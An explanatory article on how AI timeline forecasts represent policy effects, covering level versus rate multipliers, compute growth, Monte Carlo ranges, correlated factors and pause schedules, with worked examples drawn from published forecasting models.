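# Policy multipliers in AI scenario forecasts: how wide to set them, how to report them, and how to justify large slowdown effects

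## What is a policy multiplier in a forecast of AI progress?

A policy multiplier is a number by which a forecasting model multiplies an input or a rate of progress to represent the effect of policy. A multiplier of 1 means the policy has no effect, a multiplier below 1 means it slows AI development, and a multiplier above 1 means it speeds development up. The phrase is descriptive and has no standard usage. Published models use their own names for the quantities that a law or treaty would change, such as investment or training compute. Anyone who quotes a model does best to keep its names.

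These forecasts estimate when AI will reach a stated level of capability, such as the ability to take over all the programming at an AI company. The arrival year is the year an AI system first reaches that level. Many start from computing power, which has grown steadily for over a decade and is easier to measure than ideas or talent.

### From computing power to a year

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. According to *AI in 2030*, a report that the research organisation Epoch AI produced for Google DeepMind, training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010.

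Capability also depends on how well developers use the chips. Software efficiency is how much capability a unit of computing power yields with the algorithms of the day. If a new training method gives the same test results for a tenth of the operations, software efficiency has risen tenfold. Effective compute combines the two:

effective compute = training compute × software efficiency

Forecasters usually count its growth in orders of magnitude, meaning factors of ten, because on that scale the contributions of hardware and software simply add up. The arrival year then follows from a division:

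years to the milestone = (orders of magnitude still needed) / (orders of magnitude gained a year)

Suppose a milestone requires 10,000 times today's effective compute, an increase of 4 orders of magnitude. Hardware adds 0.6 orders of magnitude a year (a factor of about 4) and software adds 0.4 (a factor of about 2.5). The total is 1.0 a year, so the milestone arrives in year 4. This is the baseline, the forecast without the policy whose effect someone wants to measure. The numbers are invented, though 0.6 is at the low end of the growth that Epoch reports for training compute.

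The numerator is much harder to estimate than the denominator. Epoch AI holds that compute trends cannot be used to predict when AI will match skilled humans at any cognitive task, because nobody knows how much more scaling that would take, or whether scaling would be enough. Effective compute is also somewhat hard to measure. Measuring gains in software efficiency requires comparing the compute that old and new methods need to reach the same capability, which in turn requires a measure of capability. The AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes forecasts and scenarios of AI development, made this point in August 2026 and added that treating training compute as one number that determines capability looks increasingly doubtful. Its own forecasts still use a version of this idea, assuming that each extra order of magnitude of effective compute adds the same number of points to the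 Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. The project put the index at 161 at the time, rising by 15 points a year.

The division also works only while the speed stays constant. If AI systems start to speed up AI research, each year's gain exceeds the last, and a forecaster has to add up the yearly gains until they reach the distance. If the software contribution in the example doubled every year, from 0.4 to 0.8 to 1.6, the same 4 orders of magnitude would take about 2.7 years.

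### Where policy can enter

A government or a group of companies can intervene at several points in this chain, and where they intervene matters as much as the size of the multiplier.

- Investment is the earliest. A tax on data centres or a subsidy for them changes how much money goes into chips, and so changes the 0.6 in the example.
- Chip supply comes next, through export controls or limits on chip factories. Chips are easy to detect and count, and few firms can make them. But the link from chip supply to training compute is loose. Epoch AI expects the installed stock of leading AI chips to grow 2.3-fold a year while the largest training runs grow four- to fivefold. Both can happen because a single frontier run occupies only about 2.5% of the stock. A developer short of chips could give a larger share of them to one run, so halving the supply of chips need not halve training compute.
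- Research compute is the computing power that an AI company uses for experiments, automated researchers and training, as opposed to serving customers. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes, as its simplest option, a mandatory temporary pause on improving frontier models. One way to enforce it would be to make companies spend all their compute on inference, which means running finished models. Such a rule would leave every chip in place and still take away the compute for research.
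- Software progress could slow if a law forbade certain kinds of research. It could also slow as a side effect of rules about hardware, because Epoch sees some evidence that researchers need growing compute to find better algorithms. In that case a policy aimed at the 0.6 would reduce the 0.4 too.
- Deployment rules, such as a licence for the use of AI in medicine, change neither figure directly. They reduce what AI companies earn, and lower earnings can mean less investment some years later. A model without that feedback from revenue to investment will show no effect on the arrival year at all.

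A policy multiplier can be a level factor or a rate factor. A model applies a level factor once to an amount, as when a rule halves the compute available to a company. It applies a rate factor, r, to the speed of progress for as long as the policy lasts. The inverse of r is the slowdown factor, N = 1/r, which is how many times longer the same progress takes, so r = 0.5 gives N = 2. The same number can have very different effects on the arrival year depending on which kind of factor it is, so readers can't interpret "a multiplier of 0.5" without knowing what it multiplies.

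### Models that could carry such a factor

Tom Davidson, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, built a compute-centred model of how fast AI might go on to transform the economy. Epoch AI wrote the code for it, and its *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* introduces a website where visitors can enter their own parameters and see the results. The site also reports a Monte Carlo analysis, which runs the model on 10,000 sets of parameter values drawn from stated ranges to produce a range of outcomes instead of one date. It also compares scenarios side by side. Someone could represent a policy the same way, by running the model once with the ordinary inputs and once with, say, lower growth in investment. The difference between the two runs would be the model's estimate of the policy's effect.

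In Epoch AI's *GATE* (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, 2025), the pace of AI depends on the whole economy. Investment buys effective compute, effective compute automates tasks, automation raises output, and part of the output is reinvested in AI. The model assumes a planner who chooses saving and investment to maximize the value of consumption over time. This makes a policy factor harder to handle than in the simple division. If a tax made chips more expensive, the planner would change other spending in response, so the effect on effective compute could be larger or smaller than the tax alone would suggest. Epoch advertises the model's online version as a place to try out policy interventions, but the paper discusses labour-market regulation, taxes and subsidies as extensions to the model, so users should probably not expect a ready-made control for a pause. An optional part of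 the model lets users set a gap between the value of AI research to society and the value that investors take into account. This gap lowers investment, so a modeller could use it as a rough stand-in for a restriction.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives policy the most direct route into a forecast. It forecasts a series of milestones, from the full automation of coding to superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. The first milestone, the Automated Coder, is an AI for which the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The effective compute this requires is hard to estimate. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) uses three methods, based on different measures: the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, how much AI speeds up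 software engineers, and the revenue of the leading AI company. All three gave similar dates. The update also added an explicit simulation of the leading company's training run, partly to predict what happens when a policy reduces the compute available for development. Users can therefore change the quantity that a policy would affect, such as compute, instead of guessing a single number for the whole slowdown.

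### Forecasts that leave policy out

These models could include a policy factor, but the published dates may not include one. Ajeya Cotra's report on AI timelines, an influential forecast that estimated how much compute a transformative AI would need, did not model outside events that might halt AI research. A commenter replied that if regulation delayed AI by 20 years, forecasts of this kind would look poor in hindsight because they would have omitted one of the largest influences on the date. The commenter granted that the omission is not misleading if the forecaster states it at the start. Even when stated, though, the omission is a problem for forecasts that treat compute as the main constraint on AI, because compute comes from a small number of very expensive factories that governments can find and regulate. The more weight a forecaster puts on compute, the harder it is to treat policy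 on compute as a minor matter. Another participant in the exchange, however, doubted that governments would act in time.

*AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the UK's Government Office for Science, describes five futures, from "Slow Burn", in which AI progress slows, to "Take-Off", in which it accelerates sharply. The scenarios exclude any intervention by the UK government so that officials can test their own policies against each one. They do include cooperation between nations, which is one of the six uncertainties the office used to build them. In "Augmented Growth", international standards keep AI systems mostly secure, while in "Take-Off" developers neglect safety as they race one another. An analyst who took "Augmented Growth" as a baseline and then applied a factor for international standards would count some of the same policy twice. The office also declined to estimate how likely each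 scenario is, so the scenarios do not give a probability for any arrival year.

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* assumes that recent growth will continue unless there is an obvious reason why it should not. It expects the largest models of 2030 to use about 1,000 times the compute of the largest models at the time of writing. The report lists tight regulation among the most credible causes of a break in the trend, along with a change in investor sentiment, shortages of chips or energy, and the automation of AI research, which would speed growth up. It treats policy as a reason the forecast might fail, but does not estimate the size of its effect. Growth could also slow without any policy. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that larger projects take longer to build and that investors unsure of their returns will expand step by step. If so, a multiplier applied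 to a straight continuation of the trend would overstate the effect of policy, because part of the gap between trend and outcome would have opened anyway.

For some time, the AI Futures Project was unclear about whether its forecasts allowed for non-technical slowdowns. Its supplementary materials implied that they did, while some of the forecasters were assuming there would be none. In August 2026, the project decided that its forecasts would describe what happens if AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. The forecasters consider this more informative than trying to guess the likelihood of various degrees of slowdown.

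### Conditional and all-things-considered forecasts

A forecast of that kind is conditional. It answers the question of when the milestone would arrive if no policy slowed the work. An all-things-considered forecast answers the plainer question of when it will arrive, and has to include the chance that governments or companies act. The second can be built from the first, given two more judgements:

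P(arrival by a date) = P(slowdown) × P(arrival by that date, given a slowdown) + P(no slowdown) × P(arrival by that date, given none)

In August, Brendan Halstead, one of the project's forecasters, gave a 60% chance that the Automated Coder would exist by January 2030 if progress were as fast as feasible. Suppose a serious slowdown has a 25% chance of happening and would cut that 60% to 20%. The all-things-considered probability is then 0.25 × 20% + 0.75 × 60%, or 50%. The 25% and the 20% are invented, and a forecaster would have to defend each separately.

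A forecast's label does not reliably show whether it accounts for policy. The project called Halstead's 60% an "all-things-considered" figure, but he had only lowered it from his model's 70% because the model seemed too confident. The adjustment covered errors in the model and left policy out. The project's newest forecast also leaves policy out. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect an AI that makes a company's human researchers dispensable to arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of this a little under 50%, and notes that the timelines become longer if AI companies or governments act together to limit the pace.

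That November forecast shows how far a baseline can move without any change in policy. Three months earlier, the most bullish of the forecasters had given even odds that such an AI would arrive before 2029. The forecasts changed mainly because METR, a research nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, estimated that progress at the AI company Anthropic was about twice as fast as its historical rate, with 1.3 to 3 times plausible. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at the company, but Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders can hardly check the estimate. Because a baseline can change within months, anyone who states a policy effect in years should also give the date of the baseline.

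A scenario can also include policy from the start. In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the American and Chinese governments act together and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Counted from 2026, the wait grows from 4 years to 14, which would be an average slowdown factor of 3.5. The project calls the scenario a recommendation, not a prediction, so the 3.5 is the slowdown it recommends and is not evidence that a policy would achieve it.

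## Why can a policy factor leave the forecast year almost unchanged?

The inputs to AI grow so fast that removing a large share of them once causes little delay. The milestone in the earlier example needs 4 orders of magnitude of effective compute and arrives in year 4, because effective compute grows by 1.0 order of magnitude each year. A multiplier of 0.1 could describe a rule that wiped out nine tenths of all effective compute overnight, which would delay the milestone by one year, or a rule that cut the speed of progress to a tenth, which would delay it by 36 years.

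### A single cut in the amount

A level factor m adds log10(1/m) orders of magnitude to the distance and leaves the pace of growth alone, so

delay = log10(1/m) / (orders of magnitude gained a year)

If effective compute grows tenfold a year, halving it (m = 0.5) adds 0.3 orders of magnitude to the growth needed and delays the milestone by a little under four months. A tenfold cut delays it by one year and a hundredfold cut by two. The delay is the same whether the milestone is 4 years away or 40, because the formula does not include that distance. Faster growth shortens the delay.

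A forum exchange about taxing AI chips depended on this arithmetic. One side thought it fairly obvious that a tax on GPUs, the chips that train most AI models, would lengthen timelines. The other side asked how high the tax would have to be to lengthen them by even one year, and argued that because effective compute more than doubles annually, a worldwide tax of 100% would add only months.

A 100% tax doubles the price of a chip, so a developer with a fixed budget buys half as many. If effective compute doubles every year, the developer reaches each level of compute one year later than it would have without the tax. Faster growth shortens the delay. In the example, effective compute grows tenfold a year, so a one-year delay would require a 900% tax, which raises the price tenfold. One participant had hoped that measures against hardware and software would multiply each other's effects, but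 dropped the idea after seeing that the tax would shift the growth curve to the right without making it less steep.

There were objections to the sceptics' argument. A government that wanted delay could design a harsher tax, and a few months might be worth having. One participant put the chance above 10% that governments would impose controls severe enough to cut the largest developers' effective compute by more than 99% from what it would otherwise be. As a level factor, a 99% cut delays the forecast by two years in the example. The delay would be longer if the controls tightened every year, because they would then reduce the growth rate as well. But a tax would have to rise steeply to do this. To halve hardware growth in the example, from 0.6 orders of magnitude a year to 0.3, it would have to double the price of chips every year, with rates of 100% in the first year, 300% in the second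 and 700% in the third. The estimate of "only months" also assumes that budgets stay the same. If the tax deterred investors, spending would grow more slowly and the curve would flatten.

### A lasting change in speed

Under a rate factor r, a milestone with a baseline wait of T years arrives in year T/r, and

delay = T × (1/r − 1) = T × (N − 1)

With T = 4, a policy factor of 0.8 puts the milestone in year 5, 0.5 in year 8, 0.2 in year 20 and 0.1 in year 40. Going from 0.8 to 0.7 adds only about 0.7 years, while going from 0.2 to 0.1 adds 20, so small disagreements about a very strict policy lead to large disagreements about the date. The delay also depends on the baseline. Two forecasters may agree that a treaty would halve the speed of progress, but if one expects the milestone in 2 years without the treaty and the other in 20, the treaty delays it by 2 years in the first forecast and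 20 in the second.

Few policies slow everything. A policy on hardware alone, with a factor r_h, leaves the software contribution standing:

yearly growth = 0.6 × r_h + 0.4

Halving hardware growth gives 0.7 orders of magnitude a year and arrival in year 5.7. Stopping it gives 0.4 a year and arrival in year 10. The slowdown factor in this example therefore cannot exceed 2.5 as long as software progress continues at its old pace, however strict the policy. That condition is doubtful, since researchers may need growing compute to find better algorithms. In another forum debate, one participant thought algorithmic gains were close to running out, and another replied that AI companies kept releasing models that matched their predecessors at lower cost. If hardware and software progress both stopped before the milestone, it would never arrive.

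A participant in the same debate estimated that the remaining wait would roughly double if one or two of the three sources of growth in effective compute stopped. The estimate used shares from an analysis by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, which attributes about 40% of the growth to willingness to spend more money, 40% to better algorithms, and 20% to better chips. With those shares, stopping the growth in spending leaves 60% of the speed and multiplies the wait by about 1.7. Stopping better algorithms as well leaves 20% of the speed and multiplies the wait by 5. The participant was thinking of investors running out of money, but the arithmetic is the same if a law freezes spending.

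Even a doubling may come too late to matter much. The participant imagined a milestone due in 2029 and spending that stops growing in 2028. Only one year of the wait is left to stretch, so the milestone slips to 2030. In general, if the policy starts in year s,

arrival = s + (T − s)/r

If a milestone would arrive in year 4 without a policy, halving the rate of all progress from the outset delays it to year 8. Halving the rate from year 2 delays it only to year 6, because half the progress has already been made. Halving it from year 4 has no effect, because the milestone has already arrived. Policies that take years to negotiate therefore lose much of their effect on the forecast year, and a forecaster with a short baseline will find that most of them change it little.

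Policies can also end before the milestone arrives. One that slows progress to a fraction r of its normal speed for D years then delays the milestone by D × (1 − r) years, provided that progress doesn't speed up afterwards to compensate. A complete three-year pause delays it by three years, and two years at half speed delay it by one.

A press release could describe any of the following as a 50% reduction:

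| What the policy halves | Arrival | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Effective compute, once | year 4.3 | 0.3 years |
| All progress, for the first two years | year 5 | 1 year |
| Hardware growth, permanently | year 5.7 | 1.7 years |
| All progress, from year 2 on | year 6 | 2 years |
| All progress, permanently | year 8 | 4 years |

The gap widens with stricter policies. An 80% cut in the amount delays the forecast by about eight months, compared with 16 years for an 80% cut in the speed.

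### Factors on the wait and on the yearly chance

A forecaster can also multiply the waiting time directly. Doubling a four-year wait gives year 8, the same as halving the speed, because dividing the speed by N multiplies the wait by N. The 3.5 in *AI 2040* is a factor of this kind, which is convenient because it requires no model of chips or algorithms.

Percentage slowdowns are easy to misread. If a milestone is forecast for year 4, a 50% longer wait moves it to year 6, while 50% slower progress moves it to year 8. It is also easy to make a mistake when updating the forecast. After one year at half speed, the milestone is still 3.5 years away at the old pace, so it will take another 7 years at half speed and still arrive in year 8. Someone who instead subtracts a full year from the original forecast and doubles the remaining 3 will wrongly conclude that the date has moved up to year 7.

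A fourth kind of factor acts on the hazard, which is the chance that the milestone arrives in a given year if it has not arrived already. This suits people who think AI is waiting for an insight that could come at any time. One commenter on forecasts of AI progress held that view, and concluded that no extrapolation could do better than a constant hazard. If the hazard is h every year, the median wait (the time by which arrival is as likely as not) is

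median wait = ln(0.5) / ln(1 − h)

A hazard of 16% a year gives a median arrival time of about 4 years. Halving the hazard to 8% raises the median to 8.3 years, which is close to the effect of a rate factor of 0.5. But the halved hazard still leaves a 15% chance of arrival within two years, down from 29%, while in the model with fixed speeds that chance is zero with or without the policy.

Halving the hazard delays the forecast much less when the hazard is rising. Suppose the yearly chance is 5%, then 10%, 20%, 40% and 80%. The cumulative chance passes one half during year 4. A policy that halves each yearly chance gives 2.5%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 40%, and the cumulative chance then passes one half during year 5. The halved series is the original delayed by a year, so the policy delays the forecast by about one doubling time, much as a level factor would. Halving the hazard can therefore add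 four years to one forecast and one year to another, although both started with a median in year 4.

### Insensitivity built into a model

Readers can see the formulas in these examples. In a large simulation, the structure can keep an input from changing the forecast date much without readers, or even the modellers, noticing. This happened with the timelines model for *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. The model forecast when the leading company would have a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, much faster and more cheaply.

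One version of the model extrapolated the time horizon, METR's measure of how long a task an AI can complete, counted in the time a human needs for it. The forecasters required a success rate of 80% and started from a horizon of 15 minutes. They gave roughly 40–45% of the weight to a curve on which the first doubling takes 4.5 months and every later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The blogger titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, added up the doublings. With t₁ for the first doubling time and d = 0.9 for the ratio between one doubling and the next,

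4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 + … = t₁ / (1 − d) = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

After 45 months the curve has passed through infinitely many doublings. The formula includes neither the starting horizon nor the horizon that a superhuman coder needs. As titotal pointed out, the curve would still reach a superhuman coder before the end of 2029 if the starting horizon were a nanosecond and the required horizon were a trillion years.

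Another reader had already tried a similar change, replacing 15 minutes with 15 nanoseconds. The most likely arrival date was still the middle of 2026, though the median was 2035. One of the forecasters fairly replied that medians ranging from 2027 to 2035 were substantially different results. The median could move because more than half of the simulations used other curves. The forecaster later agreed that the behaviour at very low starting values was unreasonable.

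A policy factor can leave the forecast year almost unchanged or delay it by years, depending on whether it applies to the starting horizon or to the speed. If the requirement is about 16,000 hours, it is 16 doublings above 15 minutes. A policy that halved the starting horizon would add a seventeenth doubling, which would take only 0.8 months. A policy that halved the speed would raise t₁ to 9 months and move the end of the series from 45 months to 90. An analyst who tried only the first policy might conclude that policy hardly matters, even though the small effect came from the shape of the curve.

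AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* accepts the algebra but disputes how the test used it. It argues that how easily the horizon doubles depends on how capable AI already is, not on the date. Anyone who lowers the starting horizon should therefore also lengthen the first doubling, which shifts the whole curve to the right. On that reading, an AI with half the horizon is one doubling further back on the same curve, where a doubling takes 4.5/0.9 = 5 months, so the date slips by 5 months instead of 0.8. A start at 15 nanoseconds would delay the milestone by around 160 years.

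This answers the nanosecond test well. It also means that anyone who used the original simulation to study a one-off cut would have got the wrong result, unless they knew to change two inputs together.

The effect of a rate factor also depends on what drives the acceleration. In the version of the running example where the software contribution doubles every year, the wait is about 2.7 years. Suppose a policy halves all progress. If the acceleration follows a fixed schedule, perhaps because companies hire more researchers every year whatever happens, arrival moves to year 3.9. If the acceleration comes from the AI systems themselves, every stage takes twice as long and arrival moves to about year 5.5. Both cases have the same baseline, so agreeing on the baseline does not settle the policy's effect.

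Past data do not determine the shape of the curve either. titotal fitted two accelerating curves to METR's measurements, each with three adjustable numbers, and they matched about equally well. One predicted an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months. The AI Futures Project relies more on a conceptual argument: an AI that outperforms humans at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon by definition, so if such an AI ever arrives, growth must at some point become faster than exponential. This argument is a reason to expect some acceleration, but it gives little basis for estimating when the acceleration starts or how strong it is. The project corrected several errors that critics had found. Those corrections and some smaller improvements moved one forecaster's median from August 2027 to November 2029, a larger shift than most of the policies in the table above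 produce.

The project's later model, from December 2025, keeps the same family of curves, with a ratio of about 0.92 between doublings. The larger change is in how research produces progress. In the old model, if AI made software research twice as productive, software efficiency grew twice as fast for ever. The AI Futures Project had not realised it was assuming this, and the new model has diminishing returns instead. It also includes the compute that researchers need for experiments, which the old one left out, and has the leading company's compute and staff growing more slowly. With median settings, the forecast date for the superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of those five years came from AI speeding up its own development less, and about one each from experiment compute, slower growth in compute and staff, and revised estimates of other inputs.

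Experiment compute gives a policy something to act on. Diminishing returns, though, can weaken its effect. In the new model,

growth rate of software efficiency = research effort / (software efficiency)^β

where β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Halve research effort permanently, and let it go on growing at its old percentage rate from the lower base. Software progress halves at first. But software is then less advanced than it would have been, the next improvements are easier to find, and growth climbs back towards its old pace. Leaving aside the help that AI gives to research, which would prolong the loss, software efficiency ends up below its baseline by a constant factor of 2^(1/β). The policy starts out as a rate factor and turns into a level factor. With β = 1 that factor is 2, and in the running example a permanent halving of research effort delays the milestone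 by about 0.3 years, as much as a single halving of effective compute.

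## How can the range of policy effects be widened?

The calculations so far used a single value for each policy factor. Nobody knows the right value, so a forecaster will usually want a range. The simplest way to get a range is to draw the factor at random in a Monte Carlo analysis.

### One factor with a wider range

In the running example, the milestone arrives in year 4 without a policy and in year 4/r under a rate factor r. If every value of r between 0.2 and 1 is equally likely, the median arrival is year 6.7. The 10–90% range, which leaves out the earliest and latest tenths of the draws, runs from year 4.3 to year 14.3. Lowering the minimum r from 0.2 to 0.05 moves the median only to year 7.6 but widens the 10–90% range to between year 4.4 and year 27.6.

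The late end stretches so much because a small further cut in r can add decades when it is already low. Widening the range towards zero therefore mostly adds very late dates, which affect a mean much more than a median.

The forecaster also has to choose how likely each value within the range is. A forecaster who thinks in slowdown factors might treat every N from 1 to 5 as equally likely. The range is the same, since N = 1/r, but the median arrival is year 12 instead of 6.7. A third forecaster might work in ratios, so that a value between 1 and 0.5 is as likely as one between 0.5 and 0.25, and would get a median of year 8.9. These choices move the median by up to about five years, far more than lowering the bottom of the range did. Readers therefore can't reproduce a forecast if they are told only that the factor varies between 0.2 and 1.

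Policy can speed AI up as well as slow it down, as when governments subsidise chip factories or approve power plants faster, so the range can extend above 1, where most discussions of policy factors stop. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) has an "aggressive" case in which AI companies get around red tape and build faster than expected, so that by 2030 the largest training cluster costs $1 trillion instead of $200 billion. This case shows that a serious forecaster can imagine a factor above 1, but the difference in cost doesn't isolate the effect of looser rules, because the case also assumes that investors expect AI to automate much of the economy soon.

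If r is uniform between 0.2 and 1.2, the median arrival in the example is year 5.7, the 10–90% range is 3.6 to 13.3, and there is a 20% chance that policy brings the milestone forward. The gains from faster progress are limited, because doubling the speed saves two years while halving it adds four. Only new support should count as speeding progress up, because a baseline that extrapolates recent growth already includes the effect of the subsidies that helped to produce it.

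A single factor is easy to explain and vary, but it combines uncertainty about whether a government will act, how strict the rules will be, and how well they will work. A reader who sees r between 0.05 and 1 can't tell which of these the forecaster was unsure about. The factor also applies from today and never ends, which is true of hardly any policy.

### Separate factors for hardware, software and research compute

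Splitting the factor lets a forecaster say what a policy acts on. With r_h for hardware and r_s for software,

yearly growth = 0.6 × r_h + 0.4 × r_s

An export control might reduce r_h and leave r_s near 1, while a ban on certain kinds of research would reduce r_s and leave r_h near 1. Research compute is harder to add because it affects both terms. Companies use it both to train models and to look for better algorithms.

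Some modellers will be tempted to multiply the factors together. If each of three factors can fall to 0.3, their product can fall to

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027

If 0.027 is used as a rate factor, the milestone moves from year 4 to year 148, a 37-fold slowdown. Each of the three ranges looked moderate, and probably nobody intended to allow a slowdown that large.

Multiplying factors is correct when they apply to amounts. Suppose a tax on AI companies cuts their investment to 30% of what it would have been, a shortage cuts the chips each dollar buys to 30%, and a new rule cuts the share of chips available for research to 30%. Research compute is then 2.7% of what it would have been. This is a level factor, and if effective compute fell in the same proportion, the delay would be 1.6 years. Growth rates combine differently because orders of magnitude add. When a policy slows the growth of each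 input, the overall factor is a weighted average of the separate factors and can't fall below the smallest. With r_h and r_s both at 0.3, growth is 0.3 orders of magnitude a year and the milestone arrives in year 13.3. Multiplying rate factors makes sense only if each policy slows the progress that remains after the others have taken effect.

Suppose that this is the case, and that each of the three factors is uniform between 0.3 and 1. The result still depends on whether they move together:

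| How the three factors move | Median arrival | 10–90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | year 17 | years 8 to 37 |
| Always together | year 15 | years 5 to 79 |

When the factors move together, the median hardly changes, but the range is more than twice as wide. The chance that all three fall in the lowest tenth of their ranges is 1 in 1,000 if they are independent and 1 in 10 if they always move together. A forecast that gives three ranges without their correlation therefore omits most of what determines its late tail. Simulation software often treats inputs as independent unless the user specifies otherwise, so a forecaster can assume independence without noticing.

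The political factors should often fall together, because a government alarmed enough to restrict chips will probably consider restricting research as well. They can also move in opposite directions, for example if a country that blocks imported chips starts to subsidise its own.

Hardware and software are linked for a technical reason too. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that the compute available for experiments limits how fast companies find better algorithms. Halving compute growth then halves the growth of METR's time horizon once software progress has adjusted. In the running example, setting r_h to 0.5 would bring r_s down to 0.5 as well, and the milestone would arrive in year 8 instead of year 5.7. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is contestable, because it rules out a future in which AI systems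 speed up software research without more compute. Forecasters can't draw r_h and r_s independently if they accept this assumption. If they reject it, they should say how strong the link is.

### A factor that starts, deepens and expires

A schedule assigns a factor to each period, and the milestone arrives when accumulated progress equals four years at normal speed. Suppose progress continues at normal speed for two years, a treaty then halves the speed for two years, a stricter version reduces it to a fifth of normal for three years, and the treaty expires. After seven years, developers have made 2 + 1 + 0.6 = 3.6 years' worth of progress, so the milestone arrives after 7.4 years. If the stricter version never expired, the milestone would arrive after 9 years.

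Bayesian Investor's *Financial Costs of an AI Pause* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, uses a schedule of this kind to predict how a pause would affect share prices. In its scenario, an international agency restricts large data centres for two years from the start of 2028, and AI progress runs at a fifth of its unregulated speed. Training then resumes under moderate regulation, at 75%, 50% or 30% of the unregulated speed. The blogger assumed the fivefold slowdown instead of predicting exactly what the pause would cover or how the agency would enforce it.

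The same schedule in the running example, with the pause starting at once, gives the following dates:

| Speed after the pause | Arrival | Delay from the pause | Delay from later regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | year 6.8 | 1.6 years | 1.2 years |
| 50% | year 9.2 | 1.6 years | 3.6 years |
| 30% | year 14 | 1.6 years | 8.4 years |

In two of the three cases, the moderate regulation causes more delay than the pause because it lasts longer. A forecaster who estimated only how strict a pause would be, and assumed a return to normal afterwards, would miss most of the possible delay.

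Progress can also be faster after a pause than before it, so a schedule that returns to the old speed may set the later multipliers too low. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) analyses Plan A, an AI Futures Project proposal in which the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, pause frontier development in 2035 and restart it in 2040. In Gan's model, compute keeps doubling every six months during a pause, and the pace of research at a given level of capability grows with the square root of compute. Compute therefore quadruples during a one-year pause, and research restarts at twice its earlier speed.

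The end date is also uncertain. As compute grows, a country that secretly breaks the pause can catch up with the frontier sooner, which leaves the other country less time to respond. In Gan's main example, voluntary cooperation can last 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, still well short of the five years in Plan A. These numbers come from an illustrative scenario and don't predict how long a real agreement would last, but they are a reason to draw the end date from a range instead of taking it from the treaty text.

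The weakness of schedules is that they need five numbers instead of one: a start date, two levels of strictness, an end date and a speed afterwards. A forecaster may have evidence for none of them, yet a detailed schedule can still look better supported than the single factor it replaced.

### Named branches

Some policy effects don't fit on a scale from 0 to 1. For example, an agreement between governments might slow AI and also change who builds it. Forecasters can describe a few such futures in words, as named branches, and attach numbers to each.

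*Advanced AI Possible Futures*, a set of scenarios from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, starts from nine yes-or-no questions. One is whether at least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, adopt a binding framework that restricts the most advanced AI models. The answers can be combined in 512 ways. The team discarded combinations it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to decisions, and grouped the rest into about ten stories. This is a crude way to handle correlation between the answers, but readers can easily follow it. For example, the team left out arms races in which AI can't yet speed up AI research, because it thought governments would not race without that prospect.

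Annual growth in training compute ranges from 2.5-fold in the "Plateau" group of scenarios to 3.5-fold in "Take-off", or 0.40 to 0.54 orders of magnitude. This range is fairly narrow, though growth also fades faster in the slower scenarios. "Diplomacy" and "Arms Race" both start at 3.25-fold, and a major AI incident in 2028 then slows compute growth in "Diplomacy". The team chose these rates to fit the stories, so comparing "Diplomacy" with "Arms Race" shows the team's assumptions and isn't evidence of what diplomacy would do.

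The Centre for Future Generations considered assigning likelihoods to its scenarios but decided not to. This is reasonable for an exercise meant to prepare officials for several futures, but without likelihoods nobody can calculate a median or a 10–90% range from the scenarios. Readers may also assume that ten stories are equally likely, or treat the middle one as the forecast.

Epoch AI's forecast of model counts gives three cases for how many notable models will have used more than 10^26 operations in training by 2030: 61 in the conservative case, 235 in the median case and 528 in the aggressive one. The cases differ in the investment behind the largest training run, the number of notable models published each year, and how many of those models come close to the largest run in size. All three inputs are low in the conservative case and high in the aggressive one, as if they were perfectly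 correlated, so the outer cases lie further apart than most independent draws would. Epoch AI notes that its forecast leaves out any effect of regulation on the number of models, so the conservative case does not represent the result of strict regulation.

Branches are most useful when they differ only in the policy. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, ask for forecasts of this kind, which would show how timelines change under different investment, strategic or diplomatic scenarios. They argue that a bare probability tells officials little about whether a particular action would change it. (Language models drafted most of this RAND report, and the researchers directed, checked and revised the text.)

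### Separating adoption from effect

*Financial Costs of an AI Pause* describes what happens if a pause begins in 2028 but doesn't estimate how likely that is. One commenter asked for the probability. The blogger considers a pause more likely than most people do. A mixture model needs that probability because, like any all-things-considered forecast, it weights the cases with and without the policy by how likely they are.

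Suppose there is a 30% chance that governments adopt a slowdown policy. If they do, r is uniform between 0.05 and 0.5; otherwise the milestone arrives in year 4. The median is year 4, because the chance of adoption is below 50%, but the 90th percentile is year 20. If the chance of adoption is 60%, the median rises to year 9.4. A single wide factor would merge adoption and non-adoption into one continuous range and give weight to mild slowdowns that the forecaster may think unlikely.

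The jump is so sharp only because the example uses a single date as its baseline. With an uncertain baseline, the median would move more gradually, but it would still depend heavily on the chance of adoption, which needs its own evidence. Mixtures also make it easy to see where two forecasters disagree. For example, one may think a treaty would work well but will never be adopted, while the other thinks adoption is likely but the effect would be small.

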